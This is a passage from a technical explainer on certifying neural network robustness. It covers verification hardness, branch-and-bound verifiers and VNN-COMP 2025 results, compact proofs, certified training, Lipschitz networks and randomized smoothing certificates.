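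## Tightening a bound with more computation or a different model

In the worked example, $y = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, interval bounds certify a radius of 0.75, half the true value. Splitting the input range at zero closes this gap. The interval calculation is run once for $x$ between $-r$ and 0 and once for $x$ between 0 and $r$. In each half, one of the two units always returns zero, so both runs give a lower bound of $1.5 - r$ and the certified radius rises to the true 1.5.

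Changing the network can also tighten the bound. A single unit that returns $|x|$ can be used to compute the same function, $y = 1.5 - |x|$. With that unit, intervals and the product of layer constants both give a bound of 1.5 on the first attempt.

Researchers tighten bounds on real networks by splitting the problem into cases or by using a network that is easier to verify. Splitting can take impractically long, and networks that are easy to verify are usually less accurate.

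### Why exact verification is hard

If we know whether the input to each ReLU in a network is positive or negative, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the lowest margin among the inputs that produce that pattern of signs. A verifier could find the exact lowest margin overall by doing this for every pattern and keeping the lowest result. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ patterns, about a billion for 30 units and more than $10^{90}$ for 300.

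There is probably no algorithm that can exactly verify every network quickly. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. Nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-complete problem that is fast on every instance, and finding one would yield fast algorithms for all the many problems in this class.

The standard way to prove such a hardness result is to translate a known hard problem into the new one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test networks built this way from 3-SAT problems. In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to set true-or-false variables so that they satisfy every clause on a list. A typical clause is "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$".

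With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ represents this clause. It returns 1 when $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false, the only setting that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven settings. If every clause has a unit like this, the units' sum is zero exactly when the setting satisfies every clause.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and setting everything to 0.5 would make the sum zero without solving the puzzle. To rule this out, a second sum adds $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ for each variable $a$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums zero. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

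Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no known check of comparable length for the claim that no counterexample exists. The theorem also concerns the hardest possible networks to verify, so one has to try verifying a particular trained network to find out how long it takes.

### Branch-and-bound

The best current verifiers use branch-and-bound to avoid checking most of the $2^n$ patterns. The verifier first computes a quick bound on the whole problem, usually from linear relaxations. If this bound shows that the margin is always above zero, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input might have either sign and splits the problem into a positive case and a negative case. It bounds each case separately, drops those it can prove, and splits the rest again. Meanwhile it searches for a counterexample, and it can stop if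 it finds one because the property is then false.

The network $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation proves only that the output is at most 1.5. Splitting the single ReLU into its two cases proves the exact bound of 1, because the network returns $x_1$ when $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_2$ otherwise, and both inputs are at most 1.

In a larger network, splitting a unit by sign narrows the range of inputs considered in each case, which often narrows the ranges of later units and shrinks their triangles. Some of those units can then no longer change sign, so they don't need to be split. A verifier can therefore often finish after a few thousand cases, even when the number of sign patterns is far too large to check one by one. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the unsettled cases is still a correct bound for the whole problem,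 but it may be below zero.

A verifier can also split the input ranges, as in the example that opened this section. This works well when a network has few inputs. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, can split inputs on small problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks.

In practice, a looser bound that runs quickly on a graphics processor can be a better choice within each case than the tightest available relaxation, because it lets the verifier examine many more cases in the same time. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the leading verifiers have converged on fast linear bounds of this kind, with some extra constraints added. The competition's organisers observed the same convergence.

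### What verifiers could settle in 2025

VNN-COMP gives every tool hardware of equal cost and a fixed time limit for each instance, which consists of one network and one property. A tool settles an instance by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. In 2025, seven tools completed the evaluation. The table shows the share of instances that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled on four of the benchmarks.

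| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

Better algorithms have made the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, much faster to verify. When researchers first verified them, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each.

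The table also suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The image-generation networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary. The CIFAR-100 classifiers are much smaller, but a disturbance can change 3,072 inputs at once. On these classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 100 instances, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 undecided after 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed this benchmark, left out the images that a basic linear bound could certify, so these figures don't show what share of all CIFAR-100 images a verifier can settle. The networks' developers had used the same linear bound in training, which usually makes a network easier to verify.

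Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs must conflict with a counterexample, and its result is not better. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Transformers are even harder to bound. The competition's image transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with a step that is easier to bound. The previous section's language model, with 145 million parameters, is about 1,900 times as large as the largest of them. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified for it allowed only a single pixel to change.

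### One set of models and many correct bounds

For most networks, we can only estimate how much precision we lose by using a proof that takes less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task small enough to compute each model's true performance by trying every input. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

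The bounds here are on average accuracy over all inputs rather than stability around one input, but slack has the same meaning. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models, whose true accuracy averaged 99.92%. Each strategy takes a model's weights and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The table gives the average results for some of the strategies, with the approximate number of arithmetic operations per model.

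| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping terms | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, approximating the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

Every figure in the last column is correct, and all of them describe the same models. But the last row is nearly worthless on its own, because it shows only that the models get at least about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs right.

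Brute force proves a bound by running the model on every input. This is feasible when the input is four numbers, but not when it is text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,000, the number of possible inputs has 4,700 digits. Any shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works.

Gross and colleagues learned this by examining the models' weights, a practice called mechanistic interpretability. The transformers have a single attention step, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, so the largest number in the input dominates the weighted average. The model then copies whatever it attended to. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses attention but contributes almost nothing.

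The cubic proof, whose running time grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses this structure to check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because attention takes an average, a model that is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind must also be right on inputs that mix several smaller numbers. The proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but its bound is 4.6 percentage points looser. This is because it counts a mixed input as an error whenever the model fails on any of the simpler inputs that represent it, even if the model handles the mixed input correctly.

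A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it has to bound parts of the calculation separately and add up the results. This step loses most of the accuracy. Suppose a margin is the sum of $10y$ and $-10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −1 or 1. The $10y$ parts cancel, so the margin is never below −1. A proof that minimises each term separately gets 0 from the first, at $y = 0$, and −11 from the second, at $y = 1$ and $z = -1$. The resulting bound is −11, which the margin cannot reach because $y$ cannot be 0 and 1 at once.

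Moving the $-10y$ from the second term to the first before minimising removes the problem. The first term becomes zero, the second becomes $z$, and the bound is −1. Gross and colleagues applied a general version of this regrouping, which raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations and no change to the models. Knowing which quantities vary together can therefore tighten a bound as much as more computation can.

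### Noise that has to add up in the worst way

Some of what happens inside a network seems to have no useful pattern. In these transformers, the attention scores form a table with one row and one column for each number. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the table's next strongest component. The rest looks like noise, and the models work well despite it.

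A proof still has to account for the noise. If it does not describe how these leftover parts behave, it must assume they take whichever values within their limits would damage the result most. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". Ablation normally means removing a component to see whether a model can do without it, but here the proof replaces the component with the most harmful substitute.

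A worst-case bound can greatly overestimate the total error when there are many small errors. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, because most of them cancel. A proof that uses only the fact that each error is at most 1 has to allow for a total of 100. A network then multiplies these sums from one step to the next, so the overestimates multiply as well.

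The transformers show this at very small scale. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues multiplied the matrices first and approximated the result by its main pattern, the error was small. When they approximated each matrix separately, which takes less computation, they had to assume that the individual errors combined as badly as possible. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Similarly, the direct path hardly affects the models' answers, but a crude bound on its noise lowers the proved accuracy from 63.3% to almost zero.

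Understanding the model better helps up to a point. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, a short worst-case proof may be impossible for many networks that behave well. For the unexplained parts, they suggest estimating how the errors typically combine instead of bounding the worst case. The result would no longer be a guarantee, because the estimate could be wrong.

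The models in this experiment have one layer and lack several standard parts of a transformer, so we can't assume the percentages hold for larger systems. The noise problem gives no reason to expect better figures in larger systems, because deeper networks have more places for unexplained errors to combine.

### Training a network to be provable

Instead of working harder on a given network, developers can train one whose bounds are tight from the start. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives wrong answers. For robustness, the ideal loss would be the worst one that any permitted disturbance can cause. Nobody can compute this for a large network, but it lies between two numbers that are easy to compute:

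loss on an attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from a verifier's bounds

Training a network against attacks reduces the loss those attacks cause, but the certified upper bound on its worst-case loss may stay high, so the network can be robust and still impossible to certify. Certified training reduces the upper bound, which forces the worst-case loss down too.

Networks trained with interval bounds, the loosest kind in common use, consistently ended up with better certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter linear relaxations. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because tighter bounds are closer to the worst-case loss and would be expected to work better. They have proposed two main explanations.

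Jovanović and colleagues, who compared the relaxations in the previous section, blame the training process. Training changes the weights in small steps and relies on the loss changing smoothly, but some tight relaxations make the loss jump. CROWN, for instance, chooses between two lower lines for each ReLU, and a tiny change in the weights can switch that choice and abruptly change the bound. Interval bounds involve no such choice, so training can lower the loss computed from them.

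Mao and colleagues found that training with intervals produces networks on which intervals are nearly exact, because a network can reduce its interval loss by avoiding the cancellations that make intervals loose. In Melis and colleagues' summary of the finding, training without intervals does not produce such networks. On this account, a method's looseness on ordinary networks hardly matters, because training changes the network until the method gives tight bounds.

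The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how easily training finds good weights and the other what those weights are like, but they have different implications for future work. If jumps in the loss are the main obstacle, smoothing them out should eventually let tight relaxations outperform looser ones. De Palma cites work in this direction, along with evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions. The paradox may therefore be due to current training methods rather than the bounds themselves.

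Interval training alone restricts what a network can compute, because the network has to avoid cancellations. Newer methods therefore mix the two ends of the inequality, with most of the weight on attacks and a little on intervals. One of them, SABR, calculates intervals only for a small box around an attacked image, so the number it trains on is not a valid bound for the full set of permitted disturbances. Any certificate is still valid, because it comes later, from a sound verifier that checks the finished network over that full set.

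The gains depend heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer method of Melis and colleagues raises ordinary accuracy from interval training's 67.49% to 79.21%, and certified accuracy from 55.99% to 65.08%. At 8/255, it raises ordinary accuracy from 48.51% to 53.69%, but certified accuracy only from 35.28% to 35.84%.

### What provability costs

What a network loses by being trained to be provable is clearest when it is compared with one that has the same architecture and differs only in lacking that training. The teacher and student networks of Melis and colleagues are such pairs. Each student learned to give the same answers on attacked images as its teacher gives on clean ones, while an interval loss kept it provable.

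At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's certified accuracy is 35.84% and its attacked accuracy is 36.69%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage point. But its ordinary accuracy is 19.86 points below its teacher's 73.55%, and its attacked accuracy is 5.30 points below the teacher's.

The teacher's certified accuracy of about zero was measured on only ten images. Even if a quarter of all images were provable within the time limit, all ten would fail about one time in eighteen. De Palma ran a similar comparison on 500 images, with up to 600 seconds for each.

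| Test set and per-pixel limit | Network | Ordinary | Attacked | Certified (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

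(On TinyImageNet, the student's certified figure is slightly above its attacked figure only because the two come from different sets of images.)

Melis and colleagues reported a verified rate of zero for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, based on ten images, and that result holds up. They also reported about zero for TinyImageNet, again from ten images, but De Palma's verifier proved 17.4% of the images robust there for a teacher that had no certified training. The two teachers are different networks, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust a zero from ten attempts.

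To test whether the loss of accuracy came from imitating a teacher or from requiring a proof, Melis and colleagues removed the interval loss and kept the imitation. At 8/255, the student reached 77.08% ordinary accuracy and 41.64% accuracy under attack. Its teacher, which differed slightly from the earlier one, had 78.95% and 42.48%. Imitation alone therefore reduces accuracy very little, and almost all of the 20-point drop comes from the interval loss.

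How much ordinary accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be provable varies with the task. For handwritten digits with a per-pixel limit of 0.3 of the brightness range, ordinary accuracy fell by 0.58 points and attacked accuracy rose slightly. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, ordinary accuracy fell by 9.46 points. Developers can also choose how much weight training gives to provability. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the interval loss on TinyImageNet, ordinary and attacked accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. So a small weight is better than a large one, even for someone who cares only about certificates, but with no weight at all, nothing can be certified.

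The experiments tested only one family of ReLU networks with one style of training, and a network of a different design already does better. The results therefore do not rule out networks that are robust, provable and accurate at 8/255.

### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

According to Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a design by Zhang and colleagues, has 54.84% ordinary accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The student's accuracy under attack is only 36.69%, so SortNet is more robust than the student on these images. The teacher's accuracy under attack is 41.99%, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 1.6 points higher than SortNet's, and its large lead is in ordinary accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet loses its advantage at smaller radii, with 56.94% certified accuracy at 2/255 against the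 student's 65.08%.

SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of these constants, which is an upper bound on the whole network's constant, is also at most 1. The remaining task is to make that bound tight, which it rarely is in ordinary networks.

For Euclidean distance, the usual way is to make the weight matrices orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so its constant is exactly 1 and multiplying the constants loses nothing at these steps. Designers also replace ReLU with a function that preserves length, such as sorting the numbers or taking absolute values. The certificate is then the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which can be computed with one run of the network and no separate verifier.

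If nothing in training pushes the scores apart, the radii certified from a known constant are correct but too close to zero to be useful, as Brau and colleagues point out, so developers add a loss that rewards large margins. The certified radius can still be smaller than the true radius, because the score may change more slowly than the constant allows. For a network with two classes and a smooth score, this gap disappears near the boundary if the score changes at a rate of exactly 1 in its steepest direction throughout that region. The score then equals the distance to the boundary, so the certified radius is the true radius.

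Until recently, most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger brought little improvement. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. The main obstacle had been the computation needed to keep large matrices orthogonal during training. *LipNeXt* updates each matrix by a small rotation, approximated with a few matrix multiplications, and removes the accumulated errors once in each pass through the data.

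Convolutions, the basic operation of most image classifiers, were another difficulty. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image. Hu and colleagues prove that, on a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts, combined with orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks, and performance was still improving at the largest sizes. These results are for Euclidean distance, so they cannot be compared with the figures for 8/255 per pixel.

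The best accuracy under attack is still much higher than any of these certified figures. Brau and colleagues put the record for CIFAR-10 at 74%, and such records usually limit the attack to 8/255 per pixel. Most of the gap between SortNet's 40.39% and that 74% comes from scale and data, rather than from looseness in the bound or the need for a proof. The record network was trained on 300 million generated images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, while the teacher above, a small network with seven layers, reached 41.99% without a proof. Generated images help Lipschitz networks too, adding up to eight points of certified accuracy in some cases. Brau and colleagues also cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

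### How much of the progress is tuning

Certified training has many settings, including the learning rate, the weight of the interval loss and the size of the disturbances used in training. Each combination gives a different balance between ordinary and certified accuracy, and most papers report only one such balance. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, suspected that careful tuning explained some of the reported progress. They tuned four main methods, old and new, with the same automated search, using 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, and compared the full range of trade-offs each method could reach.

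The older methods performed much better than their reputation suggested. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, one of them gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy over the best published result, though the newest methods still led. At 8/255, every method, including plain interval training, was the best choice somewhere along the range, and the differences were modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

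Kaulen and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers evaluate these methods. Researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, which should be kept for the final measurement. Kaulen and colleagues did this too in their main comparison, so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing settings on a fifth of the training images, which they had held back. Every method did worse. Holding images back may also leave fewer to train on, which could account for part of the drop, but Kaulen and colleagues take the result as evidence that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance on new images.

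Tuning on the test set weakens some claims more than others. Melis and colleagues' student beats the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and a lead that small could easily come from tuning. The finding that almost no slack remains is more secure, because each certificate is a proof about one network and one image and remains valid however the developers chose their settings. But tuning on the test set inflates the estimated share of new images that can be certified.

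The same experiments show roughly how much extra computation helps once a network is easy to verify. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for one method and from 1,585 hours to 227 for another. The best trade-offs stayed the same. On networks trained to be provable, the verifier quickly settles most of the images it can, and the remaining hours go to images that it mostly fails to settle.

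## Certificates from averaging over random noise

The verifiers described so far analyze a network's weights, and they struggle with large networks that weren't trained to be verifiable. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and derives a certificate from the size of the majority. Because this works for networks of any size or design, it could certify predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs when other methods could not.

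### The vote and the certified radius

Call the original network the base classifier. Smoothing adds an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier's answer for a picture is the label that the base classifier returns most often on such noisy copies. Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier returns this label on one noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $p$ is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same under every disturbance with a Euclidean size below

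$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 1.28 at $p = 0.9$ and 2.33 at $p = 0.99$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.64 if the base classifier returns "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies, and 1.16 if it returns "cat" on 99%.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

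1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run it on a large fresh set of noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often that label comes up.
3. Calculate a lower limit on $p$ that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%. The usual choice is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of such counts instead of an approximation.
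4. If the limit is above 0.5, put it into the formula and report the label and radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the reported radius too large. It applies separately to each picture, however unusual the picture is.

The certificate covers only the vote. A tiny change to the picture may still fool the base classifier, so a developer who certifies the vote but deploys the base classifier alone to save compute has no certificate for the deployed system. For everyday predictions with the vote, Cohen and colleagues used fewer noisy copies than for certification and let the system abstain when the vote was close. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed answer, but can make the vote so close that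 the system often abstains.

Noise also lowers accuracy, even though developers train the base classifier on noisy images. On 500 ImageNet images, ordinary accuracy was 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1.0$. More noise made larger certified radii possible, but for fewer images. Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$, and 12% at a radius of 3.0 with $\sigma = 1.0$.

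### Why the worst case is a flat wall

Suppose a disturbance moves the picture from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The noisy copies of $x$ form one cloud of points, and the noisy copies of $x + \delta$ form another that partly overlaps it. We know only that the region where the base classifier returns "cat" contains a share $p$ of the first cloud. We need to find the smallest share of the second cloud that this region could contain.

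To build the worst region, we label points "cat" in order of how many times more likely they are in the first cloud than in the second, starting with the highest ratio, and stop when the region holds a share $p$ of the first cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, no other region with the same share of the first cloud holds less of the second. *UniCR* (2022) states the lemma for any two distributions that have densities, so the argument also works for other kinds of noise.

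For two normal clouds of equal spread, the relative likelihood of a point depends only on how far it lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For this region to contain a share $p$ of the first cloud, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The disturbance moves the cloud's centre towards the boundary, and "cat" keeps its majority until the centre reaches it.

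With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the worst-case decision boundary is 1.16 from the input. A disturbance of size 0.5 can lower the share of "cat" votes to 91% at worst, and one of size 1.0 can lower it to 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to half, so the certificate doesn't cover larger disturbances.

### Tight for all classifiers together, loose for one

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For every disturbance larger than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes. That classifier has a flat decision boundary. A linear base classifier also has a flat boundary, so its certified radius equals the true radius.

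Earlier proofs for the same method were not tight. Cohen and colleagues restate the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues, which gives a radius of 0.28 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$. Their own 2019 formula gives 1.16 for the same classifier and votes, so the better proof made the certified radius about four times as large.

The certified radius is the largest that holds for every classifier with a given $p$, but it can be much smaller than the true radius of a particular one. Suppose a base classifier ignores the picture and returns "cat" at random 99% of the time. No disturbance affects the vote, so the smoothed classifier's true radius is infinite. The formula still gives 1.16, even if $p$ is known exactly, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary at that distance would produce the same 99%. The entire gap arises because the certificate uses only $p$ and so must hold for the least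 robust classifier with that value.

Some of the missing information is already in the votes. The formula above assumes that all the losing votes go to a single rival. The full version uses the winner's probability $p_A$ and the runner-up's probability $p_B$:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If the winner gets 60% of the votes and no rival gets more than 10%, the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.38, compared with 0.13 from the simpler formula.

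### What a limited number of votes can prove

Sampling adds slack of a different kind. Consider a base classifier that returns "cat" for every possible input. Here $p$ is exactly 1, and the formula correctly gives an infinite radius. But nobody can establish from a finite number of votes that $p$ is exactly 1. After $n$ unanimous votes, the most one can conclude with 99.9% confidence is that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$, because with any smaller $p$ a unanimous result would have had a probability below 0.1%. This puts a cap on the certified radius of every classifier, however robust it is:

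| Noisy copies, all unanimous | Largest certifiable radius | The same for $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83σ | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Raising the cap by taking more samples soon becomes impractical. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Adding more noise raises the cap without extra computation, but it lowers accuracy.

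The cap explains why, in many published graphs, certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops straight to zero. The drop comes at the largest radius that the number of samples can certify, and the model may be stable well beyond it. Away from the cap, the number of samples matters much less. If 99% of the votes go to one label, allowing for sampling error shrinks the radius by about 2% with 100,000 votes and by about 15% with 1,000. Extra samples therefore mainly help with pictures on which the vote is even closer to unanimous.

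The number of votes is a serious constraint when each run takes a lot of computation. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smoothed language models trained to recognise malicious network traffic. Each vote required a call to a language model, so Li used only 200 votes per input. The median certified radii ranged from about 0.45 to 0.96 across noise levels from 0.25 to 1.00. With 200 votes and $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is capped at 0.46, almost the same as the smallest of these medians. This suggests that many of the votes were unanimous and that the number of votes, rather than the model, determined the radius.

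### Gaps between certificates and attacks

Cohen and colleagues tested how far the certified radius falls short of the true one by attacking an ImageNet classifier smoothed with $\sigma = 0.25$. For each correctly classified image with a certified radius $R$, they searched for a disturbance that changed the smoothed answer. They found one within $1.5R$ for 17% of the images and within $2R$ for 53%, so the true radius is less than twice the certified one for just over half the images.

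For the other 47%, the certificate may be looser or the attack may have been too weak. There are reasons to suspect a weak attack. It raised the classifier's average error over noisy copies, which doesn't necessarily change the majority prediction, and Cohen and colleagues say that effective attacks on smoothed classifiers were outside the scope of their paper. It also took 20 steps of size 0.1, so it could travel at most 2.0. For the most strongly certified images, the search area extended to about 1.95, twice the largest certifiable radius, so the attack could reach the edge only by moving in almost a straight line.

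A later comparison has a different weakness. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was clearly higher than certified accuracy. But they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, which accounts for part of the gap. They acknowledge that a direct attack, or a stronger one, would probably have lowered the accuracy under attack.

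*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* also tests a smoothed model, but one that outputs a number instead of a label. The model estimated the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, and a certificate guaranteed that the estimate would move by no more than 10 degrees. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the paper's attack succeeded on 82 of 100 samples. On those 82, the average certified radius was 0.146 and the average attack radius was 0.504. The average ratio of attack radius to certified radius was 3.4 and the median was 3.48, so a few extreme cases do not account for the average.

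The ratio reflects both kinds of slack, from unused information and from caution about sampling error, as well as any nearer failures the attack missed. The experiment does not separate their contributions. On two of the 100 samples, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at 0.39 times that radius. The paper attributes this to sampling error, which its confidence intervals are supposed to allow for in a small share of cases. But unlike the Clopper–Pearson intervals used for votes, those intervals are exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

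The regression paper compares its result with earlier work on classifiers, citing Cohen and colleagues for the point that true robustness often exceeds certified robustness by a factor of two or more. The attack results give this limited support, since they rule out a factor of two for 53% of the images and leave the question open for the rest. The two experiments also differ in task, noise level and kind of guarantee, so they do not show that regression certificates are looser than classification certificates.

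### Using more information about the model

One way to tighten the bound is to rule out the worst case that the formula allows. In that case, the base classifier's score for "cat" drops from 1 to 0 at once across a flat boundary. If the score can change only at a limited rate $L$ (its Lipschitz constant), the drop must be spread over a distance of at least $1/L$. Delattre and colleagues derived the certified radius under this limit for a smoothed classifier that averages scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes.

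The correction is useful only when the ramp is wide compared with the noise. With much more noise, the ramp is effectively a wall and the gain disappears. In the paper's main illustration, $L$ is 4 and $\sigma$ is 0.12, so the ramp is about twice as wide as $\sigma$. The formula then gives a radius about 18% larger when the two leading labels are nearly tied, and the gain shrinks as the gap between them grows.

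It is hard to prove a value for $L$ that is small enough to be useful. For one ordinary image classifier trained with noise, a search for steep points suggested a constant of 19, while the product of the layer constants was 9.7 billion. That product is a valid bound, but it makes the ramp so narrow that the correction is worthless. The value of 19 would help, but the search may have missed a steeper point. Delattre and colleagues also calculated the correction only at the picture itself, without checking the whole neighbourhood. They therefore offer the larger radius as an explanation of the gap between certificates and attacks, and say it is not a guarantee.

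The regression paper uses the noisy runs to estimate how much the base model's output varies under noise and how steeply the smoothed output changes at the input. On a task of estimating people's ages from photographs, adding the steepness estimate raised the average certified radius from 1.65 to 2.15, with the same network and the same noise. This 30% increase comes from a tighter bound, provided the paper's approximate confidence intervals hold.

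Delattre and colleagues also tightened the confidence intervals, which reduces the slack from sampling. The formula with $p_A$ and $p_B$ needs limits on several probabilities at once, and the chance that any of them is wrong must stay below 0.1%. The standard method divides this 0.1% equally among the labels, which for ImageNet's 1,000 labels lowers the cap for 10,000 unanimous votes from 3.20σ to 2.99σ. Delattre and colleagues instead use a small first sample to pool the unlikely labels, which usually leaves three to five groups. With four groups, the cap is about 3.15σ.

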